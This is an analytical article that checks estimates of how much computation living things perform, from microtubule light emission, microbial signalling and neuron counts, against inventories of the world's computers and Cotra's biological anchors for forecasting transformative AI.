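The yield rose by 66% at one wavelength and 35% at the other when tubulin pairs were part of a microtubule. The direction fits superradiance, but the size does not. Babcock and colleagues' own model predicts a rise of only a few percent, so either something besides the modelled effect raised the yield or the measurement overstates it. (*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, a review, makes the rise look larger still. It sets the microtubule value of 17.6% against 6.8% for tubulin pairs, a figure that includes light absorbed by other amino acids.)

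A yield can also rise because other losses shrink. Babcock and colleagues think this unlikely, since losses increased when tryptophan became part of tubulin. Measuring how long the emission lasts would help separate the two explanations, but they did not measure it. Doing so would take more than one instrument, and they doubted that the light's complicated decay would give a reliable rate.

The measurement is difficult because microtubules scatter light, and an instrument can mistake scattered light for absorbed light. Gassab and Craddock (2026), in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*, ran a similar experiment and reported results with and without a correction for scattering. (Craddock had earlier co-written theoretical papers on microtubules with Kurian.) At 280 nanometres, the yield rose by 6% without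 the correction and 47% with it. At 295 nanometres, where the test is cleaner because tryptophan accounts for more of the absorption, the yield fell by 59% without the correction and rose by 13% with it. They concluded that it is unsettled whether the yield rises or falls at that wavelength, and they listed ordinary explanations for changes in yield, such as changes in the molecules' surroundings and reabsorption of the emitted light.

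Theory also suggests that the effect is weak in real cells. Superradiance requires order, and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes modelling in which even partly randomizing the tryptophans' directions destroyed it. Gassab and Craddock built virtual microtubules from 3,100 snapshots of a moving tubulin molecule and found much weaker superradiance than in a rigid structure. Babcock and colleagues simulated a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organize cell division. Its fastest state emitted about 3,600 times faster than a single tryptophan without disorder, but only about 20 times faster with energy variations typical of room temperature.

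There is better evidence that energy moves along microtubules. *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which energy travelled several nanometres. But energy can hop from one molecule to the next without any collective emission.

None of these experiments tested whether a cell uses the light. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Babcock and colleagues suggested that superradiant states could carry information quickly through the brain, or protect cells by re-emitting harmful ultraviolet energy. Both ideas are conjectures about living cells, based on simulations and experiments with purified proteins.

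### From light emission to 10^41 operations

Kurian treats each fibre as a computer that takes as long to perform one operation as its fastest light emission lasts. The calculation covers eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

1. Eukaryotes contain 465 billion tonnes of carbon.
2. At one nanogram of carbon per cell, that is 4.65 × 10^26 cells.
3. At 100 superradiant fibres per cell, they have 4.65 × 10^28 fibres.
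4. At 10^13 operations per second, the fibres together perform 4.65 × 10^41, which Kurian rounds to 10^41.
5. The Earth is about 1.4 × 10^17 seconds old, so the running total is 6.7 × 10^58.

Kurian gives the total as no more than 10^60, about 15 times what his inputs produce. That is safe as an upper bound, and the difference changes a crossover date by only four doublings, or eight years. The difference matters more for the paper's central conjecture, which links life to the cosmos. Kurian estimates that the observable universe can have performed 10^120 operations and proposes that life's total is the square root of that number. He also equates life's total with the age of the universe measured in Planck times, each 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds long. That age is 8 × 10^60 Planck times, 120 times more than the inputs give for life. A rough match between such numbers is weak evidence of a connection,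 especially when one input, 100 fibres per cell, is a round number for which Kurian cites no measurement.

The number of cells is uncertain as well. Juckett's much lower count, about 10^25 plant cells, would reduce Kurian's total almost 50-fold.

The rate of 10^13 per second is harder to defend. Kurian attributes it to calculated lifetimes and ultrafast absorption measurements, citing two papers, including one by Babcock and colleagues. A single tryptophan takes about 1.9 nanoseconds to emit a photon if it loses no energy in other ways, so emitting 10^13 times per second would require a speed-up of 19,000. The largest speed-up Babcock and colleagues project is about 7,000, for a large, perfectly ordered bundle of microtubules. With the speed-up of 20 that remained in the disordered centriole, the rate would be 10^10 per second.

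It is also unclear what the 10^13 applies to. Kurian assigns it to the whole bundle of fibres in a nerve cell when calculating for the human brain, but to each fibre when calculating for the biosphere, and then multiplies it by 100 fibres per cell.

### The Margolus-Levitin limit

Kurian defends the speed by comparing it with a physical limit. The Margolus-Levitin theorem, which Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998, sets the minimum time a physical system needs to change from one state to a perfectly distinguishable one, such as a bit changing from 0 to 1. The more energy the system has, the shorter this minimum time is.

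The proof, which Kurian reproduces, is short. A quantum state is a mixture of components with definite energies E_n, measured from the lowest possible energy, and with weights p_n that add up to 1. Each component oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is

S(t) = Σ p_n × exp(−iE_n t/ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The new state is perfectly distinguishable from the old one when S(t) is zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Putting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the components gives

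Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) Im S

where E is the average energy, and Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. When S is zero, both parts are zero, which leaves

t ≥ πħ/(2E)

Tryptophan absorbs ultraviolet photons with an energy of about 4.4 electronvolts. With that much energy, a system could change state at most 4 × 10^15 times per second. Kurian's rate of 10^13 per second is about 400 times lower, so it is within this limit.

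The theorem limits how fast a system can change with the energy it has, but it does not show that the energy is available. Kurian's estimate fails because it requires far more energy than life on Earth can get. Each operation uses one photon of 4.4 electronvolts, or 7 × 10^-19 joules, so 10^41 operations per second would take 7 × 10^22 watts, about 400,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

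Reusing photons would barely help. Microtubules in Babcock and colleagues' experiment re-emitted fewer than one in five of the photons they absorbed, so even if another fibre caught every emitted photon, each original photon would support only about 1.2 operations. Sunlight would supply very few of the photons, because the ozone layer absorbs nearly all light at 280 nanometres. Cells would have to make the photons themselves, and Kurian points to the extremely faint light that metabolism gives off. If life turned all the energy it captures into 280-nanometre photons, it would have enough for 10^32 to 10^33 operations per second.

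Kurian calculates that a human brain computing this way would have to get rid of up to 10^5 watts of heat. He calls that sustainable because over 30 years it would add up to only 0.1% of the energy equivalent of the brain's mass (E = mc²). But a brain can't convert its mass into energy. It runs on food, which supplies the whole body with about 100 watts, and 10^5 watts of heat would bring the brain to boiling point in about four seconds.

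The table shows how these changes affect life's rate. The last column gives how far each change shifts the crossover date from the one implied by Kurian's 10^41, assuming computing doubles every two years.

| Calculation | Operations per second | Shift in crossover date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurian, as published | 10^41 | – |
| Kurian's inputs without rounding | 5 × 10^41 | 4 years later |
| 10^13 per cell instead of per fibre | 5 × 10^39 | 9 years earlier |
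| Speed-up of 20, from the disordered centriole | 5 × 10^38 | 15 years earlier |
| All of life's energy turned into 4.4-electronvolt photons | 1 × 10^32 to 1 × 10^33 | 52 to 59 years earlier |
| Lloyd and Reilly, as published | 10^33 to 10^35 | 40 to 53 years earlier |
| Lloyd and Reilly, with 1 to 10% of energy going into bio-ops | 6 × 10^30 to 6 × 10^33 | 48 to 68 years earlier |

### Lloyd and Reilly's reply to Kurian

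Kurian's method for the universe follows earlier work by Lloyd. In his first public reaction, Lloyd applauded Kurian's "bold and imaginative efforts" (quoted in Space Daily) and said that living systems compute vastly more than artificial ones (quoted by Puiu in ZME Science). Lloyd and Reilly's paper followed about two months after Kurian's. They wrote that they "came up with rather different numbers" when trying to verify Kurian's results, and they thanked Kurian for productive discussions.

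Their paper is the most direct published response to Kurian, but it misdescribes his method. They say that his upper bound, 10^60, assumes that life devotes its entire mass-energy to computation. Kurian uses mass-energy for the universe, but for life he counts fibres. A bound based on life's mass-energy would be far higher than 10^60. Applying the Margolus-Levitin limit to the mass-energy of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things gives 3 × 10^65 operations per second, and more than 10^82 operations over the Earth's history.

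Lloyd and Reilly also describe 10^40 as Kurian's lower bound and say it comes from counting superradiant photons. In Kurian's paper, the photons give 10^60, and 10^40 is the total for nerve cells firing in the ordinary way, which he presents as the older view that his fibre count replaces. These errors don't affect Lloyd and Reilly's own estimate, but they obscure the real disagreement, which is about power. Kurian's assumption about mass is modest, but his assumption about power fails. Lloyd and Reilly avoid that assumption by starting from the power available.

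They make a larger error about machines. To show how inefficient computers are, they write that US data centres use about half a terawatt, ten times the energy that Americans consume as food. Their source, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), gives 176 terawatt-hours for 2023. That is an average of 20 gigawatts, or 0.02 terawatts, so their figure is 25 times too high. Half a terawatt is closer to the average electricity use of the whole country, since data centres used 4.4% of the national total.

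The correction reverses the comparison, because about 340 million people at 100 watts each consume 34 gigawatts of food, more than data centres used. The laboratory's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 22 gigawatts. It forecasts 464 terawatt-hours for 2028, or 53 gigawatts, which would exceed the food figure. Even the top of its range for 2030, 843 terawatt-hours, is an average of only 96 gigawatts.

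### Whether every physical change is a computation

Both papers assume that physical change is information processing. Lloyd and Reilly write that "the universe computes." In their view, a molecule's structure registers information, and a reaction that alters the molecule transforms that information. On this assumption, a count of physical events in living matter is also a count of computation.

Philosophers call the general position pancomputationalism. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose definition of computing, a rock or a wall runs almost any program, because its many changing microscopic states could be matched, after the fact, to the program's steps. Calling a wall a computer would then be uninformative. Many philosophers therefore add conditions to the definition. Some require that the system would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Others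 require that processing information be the system's function, as it is for a calculator but not for a wall.

*Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) reports that no definition of computation is both formal and broadly applicable. Researchers agree only that computation includes what digital computers do. The common idea, according to the paper, is that some of a system's variables carry information and the system's dynamics change them, but someone has to identify those variables.

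In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes and colleagues define computation narrowly, as a biological process that is reliable, repeatable and easy to model as a digital operation. A ribosome passes this test because the same RNA reliably produces the same protein. On present evidence, light emission from a microtubule does not, because nobody has identified an input that the light encodes or a part of the cell that reads it. Much of metabolism falls in between, and the article in Scientific American leaves open whether metabolic processes and gene regulation count.

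Lloyd and Reilly's requirement of a biological function partly answers the problem of the wall. Evolution determines what a molecule in a cell is for, so an observer cannot assign it an arbitrary program. But many biological functions have nothing to do with computing. When a muscle burns sugar to lift a weight, for example, it breaks chemical bonds to supply energy.

Even when a system's function is to process information, the estimate depends on what counts as one operation. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the brain performs about 10^19 bio-ops per second by counting every molecule of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse. They assume that each synapse releases about 10,000 of these molecules to deliver one signal. They get 10^15 to 10^18 if they count the firings of neurons or synapses instead, and a few times 10^12 if they count only the information in the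 pattern of nerve impulses. These counts of the same brain activity span almost seven orders of magnitude.

Lloyd and Reilly use a much coarser unit for computers than for life. They count switching a transistor as one operation at most, though it moves many electrons. Each electron that crosses a transistor at 0.7 volts loses 0.7 electronvolts, about as much energy as a bio-op. They estimate that the world's computers consume about 10^11 watts. Dividing that by 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, as they do for life, gives 6 × 10^29 to 6 × 10^30 events per second instead of 10^21.

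Counted this way, life's lead falls from 10^12–10^14 to 10^3–10^4, the ratio of the two power supplies. Computers would need 10 to 13 doublings to catch up instead of 40 to 47, so at a two-year doubling time the crossover would come 60 or more years earlier. But those doublings would have to be in electricity use, until computers consumed as much power as photosynthesis captures. More efficient chips would not help, because they do more calculations without using more energy.

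## Estimates from signals between microbes and from nerve cells

Signals between cells are safer to count than chemical bonds, because one cell produces them and another responds to them. Lingam and colleagues estimate a total of about 10^24 bits per second for microbes, and counts of nerve-cell activity give around 10^25 operations per second for all animals. In 2020 a researcher used a nerve-cell total as a high estimate of the computing needed to train a world-changing AI, and some evidence about how useful such a total is has emerged since then.

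### Signals between microbes

Many bacteria live in biofilms, layers of cells stuck to a surface and to each other, where they release molecules that their neighbours detect. Lingam and colleagues estimated the total amount of this signalling by multiplying four numbers.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes in biofilms | 7 × 10^29 | Flemming and Wuertz's count of 1.2 × 10^30 cells, with 60% in biofilms |
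| Neighbours each cell can signal to | 6 | Circles packed tightly on a flat surface each touch six others |
| Share of cells signalling at any moment | 4 × 10^-3 | 40% of cells are active, and active cells signal 1% of the time |
| Bits per second between two cells | 10^-4 | Experiments with engineered *E. coli* |

7 × 10^29 × 6 × 4 × 10^-3 × 10^-4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 bits per second

The average microbe in this estimate sends one bit about every five days. The total is large only because there are so many microbes.

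The number of cells and the number of neighbours are fairly well known. Published estimates put 40 to 80% of microbes in biofilms, a range of only a factor of two. Cells in a thick biofilm also have neighbours above and below. Tightly packed spheres each touch 12 others, so including these neighbours might double the total.

The share of cells signalling is much less certain. Lingam and colleagues say no reliable figure exists, especially for microbes deep underground. They assume 1%, which they consider very cautious in some settings. That may be too low for a well-fed laboratory biofilm, but most bacteria live deep underground or below the sea floor, where they grow so slowly that they may hardly signal at all.

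The bit rate is just as poorly supported. Two experimental results with *E. coli* are near 10^-2 bits per second, a hundred times the chosen value. One measured how fast a swimming bacterium gains information about a chemical gradient, which is sensing, not communication. The other used bacteria that researchers had engineered to convert light into a chemical signal. The chosen value of 10^-4 comes from a different engineered system, in which researchers encoded messages in the time between chemical pulses. None of these experiments measured how fast two ordinary cells in a wild biofilm exchange information, and Lingam and colleagues warn that some microbes may transmit even more slowly than the chosen value.

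The table shows how much each choice matters. Lingam and colleagues compare their total with internet traffic growing 26% a year, so the last column uses the equivalent doubling time of three years.

| Change to the estimate | Bits per second | Shift in crossover date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 × 10^24 | – |
| 12 neighbours instead of 6 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3 years later |
| Only a tenth of the cells ever signal | 1.7 × 10^23 | 10 years earlier |
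| Active cells signal all the time | 1.7 × 10^26 | 20 years later |
| 10^-2 bits per second | 1.7 × 10^26 | 20 years later |
| Both of the last two changes | 1.7 × 10^28 | 40 years later |

Their published crossover year, 2113, is therefore uncertain by decades even if internet traffic grows exactly as they assume.

The comparison also uses "bit" to mean what the receiver learns in the case of microbes, but data sent in the case of the internet, whether or not anyone learns from it. People convey about 39 bits per second when they talk, in any language, according to the figures Lingam and colleagues use, while a standard digital phone line uses 64,000 bits per second to carry a voice. (If 8 billion people each talk to about ten others for a tenth of the time, all human speech comes to only 3 × 10^11 bits per second.) Some of the phone line's extra data conveys tone and the speaker's identity,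 but most of it would disappear if the internet total counted only what people learned.

### Nerve cells may carry as much as the microbes do

Lingam and colleagues left out organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Microbes outnumber these cells about a thousandfold, so each cell would have to communicate roughly a thousand times more than a microbe for the two totals to match. The researchers say that exact figures are hard to find and that leaving these cells out makes their total a plausible lower bound.

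Nerve cells easily meet that condition. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times per second. If each signal carries one bit, the brain cells of the world's 8 billion people send one another 8 × 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^25 bits per second. Humans alone might therefore match all the microbes in the estimate. The average human neuron sends at least 50 million times as many signals as the average microbe sends bits.

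Small animals could add a similar amount. There are perhaps 10^21 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, and the best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses. At one bit per synapse per second, nematodes would add 7.5 × 10^24 bits per second. The rate is a guess, since many *C. elegans* neurons respond with gradual changes in voltage instead of distinct impulses. On these figures, the total for communication between cells is probably closer to 10^25 bits per second than to 10^24.

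### All the neurons on Earth

Kurian, whose main estimate counts protein fibres, also gives a conventional total for neurons.

1. Animals contain 2 billion tonnes of carbon.
2. Brains make up about 1% of an animal's mass, so brains contain 2 × 10^13 grams of carbon.
3. At one nanogram of carbon per neuron, that is 2 × 10^22 neurons.
4. At 1,000 operations per second, neurons perform 2 × 10^25, which Kurian rounds to 10^25.

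Kurian's neuron count is reasonable for large animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so humanity has 7 × 10^20, or 3% of the total. The count is probably too low for small animals, whose neurons weigh far less than a nanogram. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons in a body a millimetre long. If other nematodes are similar, the world's nematodes have 3 × 10^23 neurons, 15 times Kurian's total for all animals.

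The rate of 1,000 firings per second is a maximum that few neurons can reach, and the average is closer to one per second. But each firing of a human neuron sends a signal across a thousand or more synapses. Counting these signals instead of firings raises the total by about as much as using realistic firing rates lowers it, which is partly why the estimate remains about 10^25.

Kurian's estimate for protein fibres is 2.3 × 10^16 times larger than his estimate for neurons. A factor of 10^10 comes from replacing the speed of a neuron with the supposed speed of a fibre, and a factor of 100 comes from giving each cell 100 fibres. The remaining factor of about 23,000 comes from including every cell with a nucleus, whether or not it belongs to a nervous system. So most of the gap depends on how finely he divides up a cell's activity.

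### Why estimates for one brain differ so much

The same choice affects estimates for a single human brain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, collected estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. At a two-year doubling time, that range corresponds to a 77-year difference in the crossover date. Researchers disagree far less about the number of neurons in a brain. The estimates differ because they are based on different levels of detail.

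The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing at a coarse level of detail. He worked out how much computing a machine would need to do the job of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled that up to the whole brain. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used a finer level, counting every connection between neurons and assuming that each one works at full speed. Lloyd and Reilly's count of neurotransmitter molecules is finer still.

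| What one operation is | Operations per second in one brain | Shift in crossover date at a two-year doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| A step in a program that does the brain's job (Moravec) | 10^13 | – |
| A neuron firing, at 1,000 per second (Kurian's rate) | 10^14 | 7 years later |
| A signal at a synapse, at measured rates | 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 | up to 15 years later |
| A signal at a synapse, at full speed (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10^16 | 22 years later |
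| The release of one neurotransmitter molecule (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^19 | 40 years later |
| Light emission, at Kurian's 10^13 per neuron | 10^24 | 73 years later |

These numbers measure different things. Moravec's is an estimate of the hardware needed to do what a brain does, while the ones near the bottom are estimates of how many physical events happen inside it. For example, simulating the movement of every electron in a pocket calculator would take an enormous computer, but another pocket calculator can do the same sums.

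Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, uses this distinction to argue that a machine could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain usefully performs. (Yudkowsky has long written about the risks of AI, and most of the essay is an imagined debate with other forecasters.) He concedes that copying a particular person's brain might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters, but argues that designing an equally capable mind should not, because most of that detail is a by-product of how cells work.

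Part of his argument is about speed. Neurons can fire at most a few hundred times per second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can imitate a thousand slow processors by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need each result before the next step can begin. His argument about precision is similar. A chip can imitate noisy neurons with few resources, whereas neurons would need a great many synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly.

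He also points out that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for its computation. This is weaker support, since a system can waste energy on each operation without performing unnecessary operations. But it does show that evolution had not brought neurons near this physical limit, which makes it less likely that the brain uses computation optimally.

Yudkowsky takes one source of extra detail more seriously. A neuron can change its connections by making different proteins, and he thinks this process could turn out to involve more computation than anyone expected. Moravec's estimate leaves it out. Including it would still be a correction to a count of useful work, which is very different from counting every molecule.

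### The evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) introduced an estimate of the total computation done by all nervous systems to AI forecasting. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded AI safety research and wanted to know when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. TAI is AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that much.

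No one knew how much training was necessary, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology. Three start from a neural network slightly larger than the brain and differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on whether it did well. The weight on each comparison is Cotra's probability that it is the right one.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
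| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, raised about 1,000-fold or more | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
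| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor adds up the estimated computation of nerve cells since neurons first appeared. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, and that each performed 10^4 FLOP/s, for a combined 10^25 FLOP/s. Neurons first appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

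(A later essay by Scott Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, which is 10,000 times too high.)

Kurian's 2 × 10^25 operations per second, sustained over the same 600 million years, would total 4 × 10^41. This agrees with Cotra's figure partly by luck, since Kurian's total comes mostly from larger animals and Cotra's from worms. But the anchor does not depend on worms alone, since Cotra estimates that today's human brains together perform another 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes an upper bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, based on thermodynamics, which is about a sixth of Cotra's figure, or two to three doublings lower.

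Cotra thought, for several reasons, that training would probably need less than 10^41. Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which may be far larger than a search for intelligence requires. Luck also affects which animals survive, so survival is a noisy measure of which ones are better, and engineers could design cleaner tests.

Cotra still did not lower the figure, because it also leaves out whatever came before true neurons and the possibility that simulating a simple animal's DNA would take more computation than simulating its few nerve cells. Cotra called letting these errors offset each other "an easy fudge". The count also omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, without which they would have nothing to adapt to.

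Combining the anchors with forecasts of hardware, spending and better algorithms gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that forecasters overlook this only because they understand it less well.

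Yudkowsky also criticizes evolutionary totals. He recalls a calculation from around 2006 that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain, though he says he has forgotten the exact figure. He thought at the time that this was far too high, and he argues that anyone could have known the direction of the error. Someone would re-run evolution only if they had no idea how to design a mind. People discover methods that need less computation and seldom forget them, so an estimate based on the known method that needs the most will usually be too high. He considers it a mistake to treat such an estimate as a median, equally likely to be too high or too low.

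Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he treats Cotra's estimates as a soft upper bound, because by the time an expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one. On this reading, Cotra does not have to predict which method will work. Karnofsky had made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

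An upper bound is useful only if the computation-heavy method it assumes would work. Yudkowsky doubted it would. He expected the design behind 2021's language models, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading model of 2020. Karnofsky thought something close to that design probably would work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation.

This doubt is weaker for the evolution anchor, because natural selection has produced intelligence at least once. But one success does not show that 10^41 operations, the number evolution used on Earth, are usually enough. Any species able to do this calculation must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a million others, so a second attempt might need many more operations.

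The two also disagreed about the track record of AI forecasts. Yudkowsky noted that Cotra's median was about 30 years away, which is the proverbial forecast for human-level AI. Karnofsky replied that actual forecasts don't follow that pattern closely. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who used the report had medians of 15 years or less. He also argued that if his expectation of around 2060 was roughly right, "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades.

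### What has happened since

By 2026 the forecast of 2052 looked too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traces most of the error to the assumed growth rate of "effective compute", which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared data from Epoch AI with the assumptions in Cotra's model and a successor by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

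They were close on spending and on the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithms, which had improved threefold a year instead of the expected 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found that progress was actually slower on the image test, because researchers had already made the easy gains there, while frontier AI still had a lot of room to improve. Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had studied least.

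The crossover formula shows how much the growth rate matters. The table starts from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, Alexander's round figure for GPT-3, and holds each growth rate constant. (Cotra's own model let growth slow down over time, so these are not her dates.)

| Anchor | FLOP | Year reached at 3.6-fold a year | Year reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
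| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, replacing the medium-horizon anchor with the evolution anchor raises the compute requirement by more than six orders of magnitude but delays the date by only six years. Correcting the growth rate moves the evolution anchor's date by 15 years. Alexander reports a similar result for the full models. Keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible barely changes the forecast, but using Epoch AI's growth figures in Davidson's model brings its date forward to 2030.

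Alexander thinks Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were each partly right in their dispute. No new paradigm had replaced deep learning by 2026, and progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra expected. Yudkowsky's guess that the existing approach would soon stall was wrong, although developers did add new methods, such as letting models reason at length before they answer. But Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's other argument has held up, which was that AI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better.

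Anthropic has since provided a figure to compare with the anchors. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about tracking AI progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to the post points out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

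Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 was equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is just above the lifetime anchor's median, more than a hundred times below the short-horizon anchor and about a trillion times below the evolution anchor. It is debatable whether these models count as transformative, so the comparison does not rule out any of the anchors.

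It does weaken the evolution anchor as a guide to how much computation a given ability requires. All the nervous systems in Cotra's calculation together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so they reach 10^26 operations in ten seconds. Cotra made the same argument in 2020 about AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Its training used about 10^23 FLOP, less than one second of evolution, so if machines learned only as efficiently as evolution does, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, probably something like tiny jellyfish. The Claude models were trained with up to a thousand times more computation than AlphaStar, but ten seconds of evolution would still put them at the same stage by this reasoning.

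## Inventories of the world's computers

The other number in the crossover formula is C, the operations per second that all the world's computers could perform. Estimates of C from 2025 run from 10^20 to 10^28, a range of about 27 doublings, or about 53 years at a two-year doubling time. The range is this wide even though computers should be easier to count than cells, since companies sell them and publish their revenue. Researchers disagree somewhat about how many machines exist, but far more about which machines to include and what counts as an operation.

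An inventory is a sum with one term for each type of device and year of sale:

C = Σ (units sold × operations per second per unit × share still in use)

Manufacturers rarely publish unit sales, so researchers often estimate them by dividing revenue by an average price. They take speeds from specification sheets or benchmark tests. The share still in use is mostly guesswork, because nobody records when people throw computers away.

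That guess matters less when capacity grows quickly. If the total capacity ever sold triples each year, devices more than three years old account for only 1/27 of it, so whether they still work makes little difference. If it grows 25% a year, they account for about half.

### Sixty technologies, 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López made the most detailed count, covering 60 technologies for storing, communicating and computing information. They measured computing in instructions per second. An instruction is one basic command to a processor, and later researchers have treated it as roughly equal to one FLOP. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* quotes the computing totals from Hilbert and López's 2012 follow-up paper.

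| Year | Instructions per second, all computers | Annual growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10^14 | – |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10^16 | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10^20 | 95% |

Over the whole period, the total grew 81% a year, which is a doubling every 14 months. That is much faster than the 58% usually quoted from the 2011 paper, because the 58% covers only general-purpose computers, such as PCs and phones. Application-specific computers, which are chips built for one kind of task, such as graphics, grew 83% a year. (The follow-up paper gives 61% and 86%, which fit the totals slightly better.)

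According to notes that the researcher Naik compiled in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI, general-purpose computers had 40% of the inventory's total capacity in 1986 but only 3%, or 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, in 2007. A forecaster who uses the 2007 general-purpose figure for C instead of the total starts five doublings further back, which is ten years at a two-year doubling time. Including specialized chips is reasonable if C means physical capacity, but less reasonable if it means computing that people could redirect to a new problem, since a chip designed for one task may be useless for another.

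Within the general-purpose group, PCs had 66% of the capacity in 2007, game consoles 25%, phones and handheld organizers 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, and supercomputers well under 1%. PCs are idle most of the time, and Hilbert and López estimated that people used only 6 to 9% of their installed capacity. Supercomputers are rarely idle, so their share of the capacity in use is larger, at about 4%.

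The long averages also cover large changes in growth rates. Two-way telecommunication grew by an average of 28% a year, but by only 6% a year from 1986 to 1993 and by 60% a year from 2000 to 2007, after broadband arrived. At 60% a year, forty doublings would take 59 years instead of 112. Storage grew more steadily, by 27% a year from 1986 to 1993, 18% from 1993 to 2000 and 26% from 2000 to 2007.

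### The AI Impacts contradiction

Nobody repeated the full inventory after 2007, so people who needed a current figure extended the old trends. Applying seven years of 81% growth to the 2007 total gives about 10^22 operations per second for 2014. Naik guessed that the true capacity was between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP/s, and noted that running all of it at once would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

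The top of that range may come from a misreading. Hilbert and López's 6.4 × 10^18 is a capacity, but at one point the notes describe it as computations that people carried out. The notes then put total capacity at a hundred times total use.

Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, checked the range against prices. The calculation was short.

1. At about 85% growth a year, capacity should have tripled since Naik's estimate, to between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s.
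2. Hardware cost about $3 for each billion FLOP/s.
3. The world's computers were therefore worth $10^14 to $10^16.
4. All the wealth in the world came to about $2.5 × 10^14.

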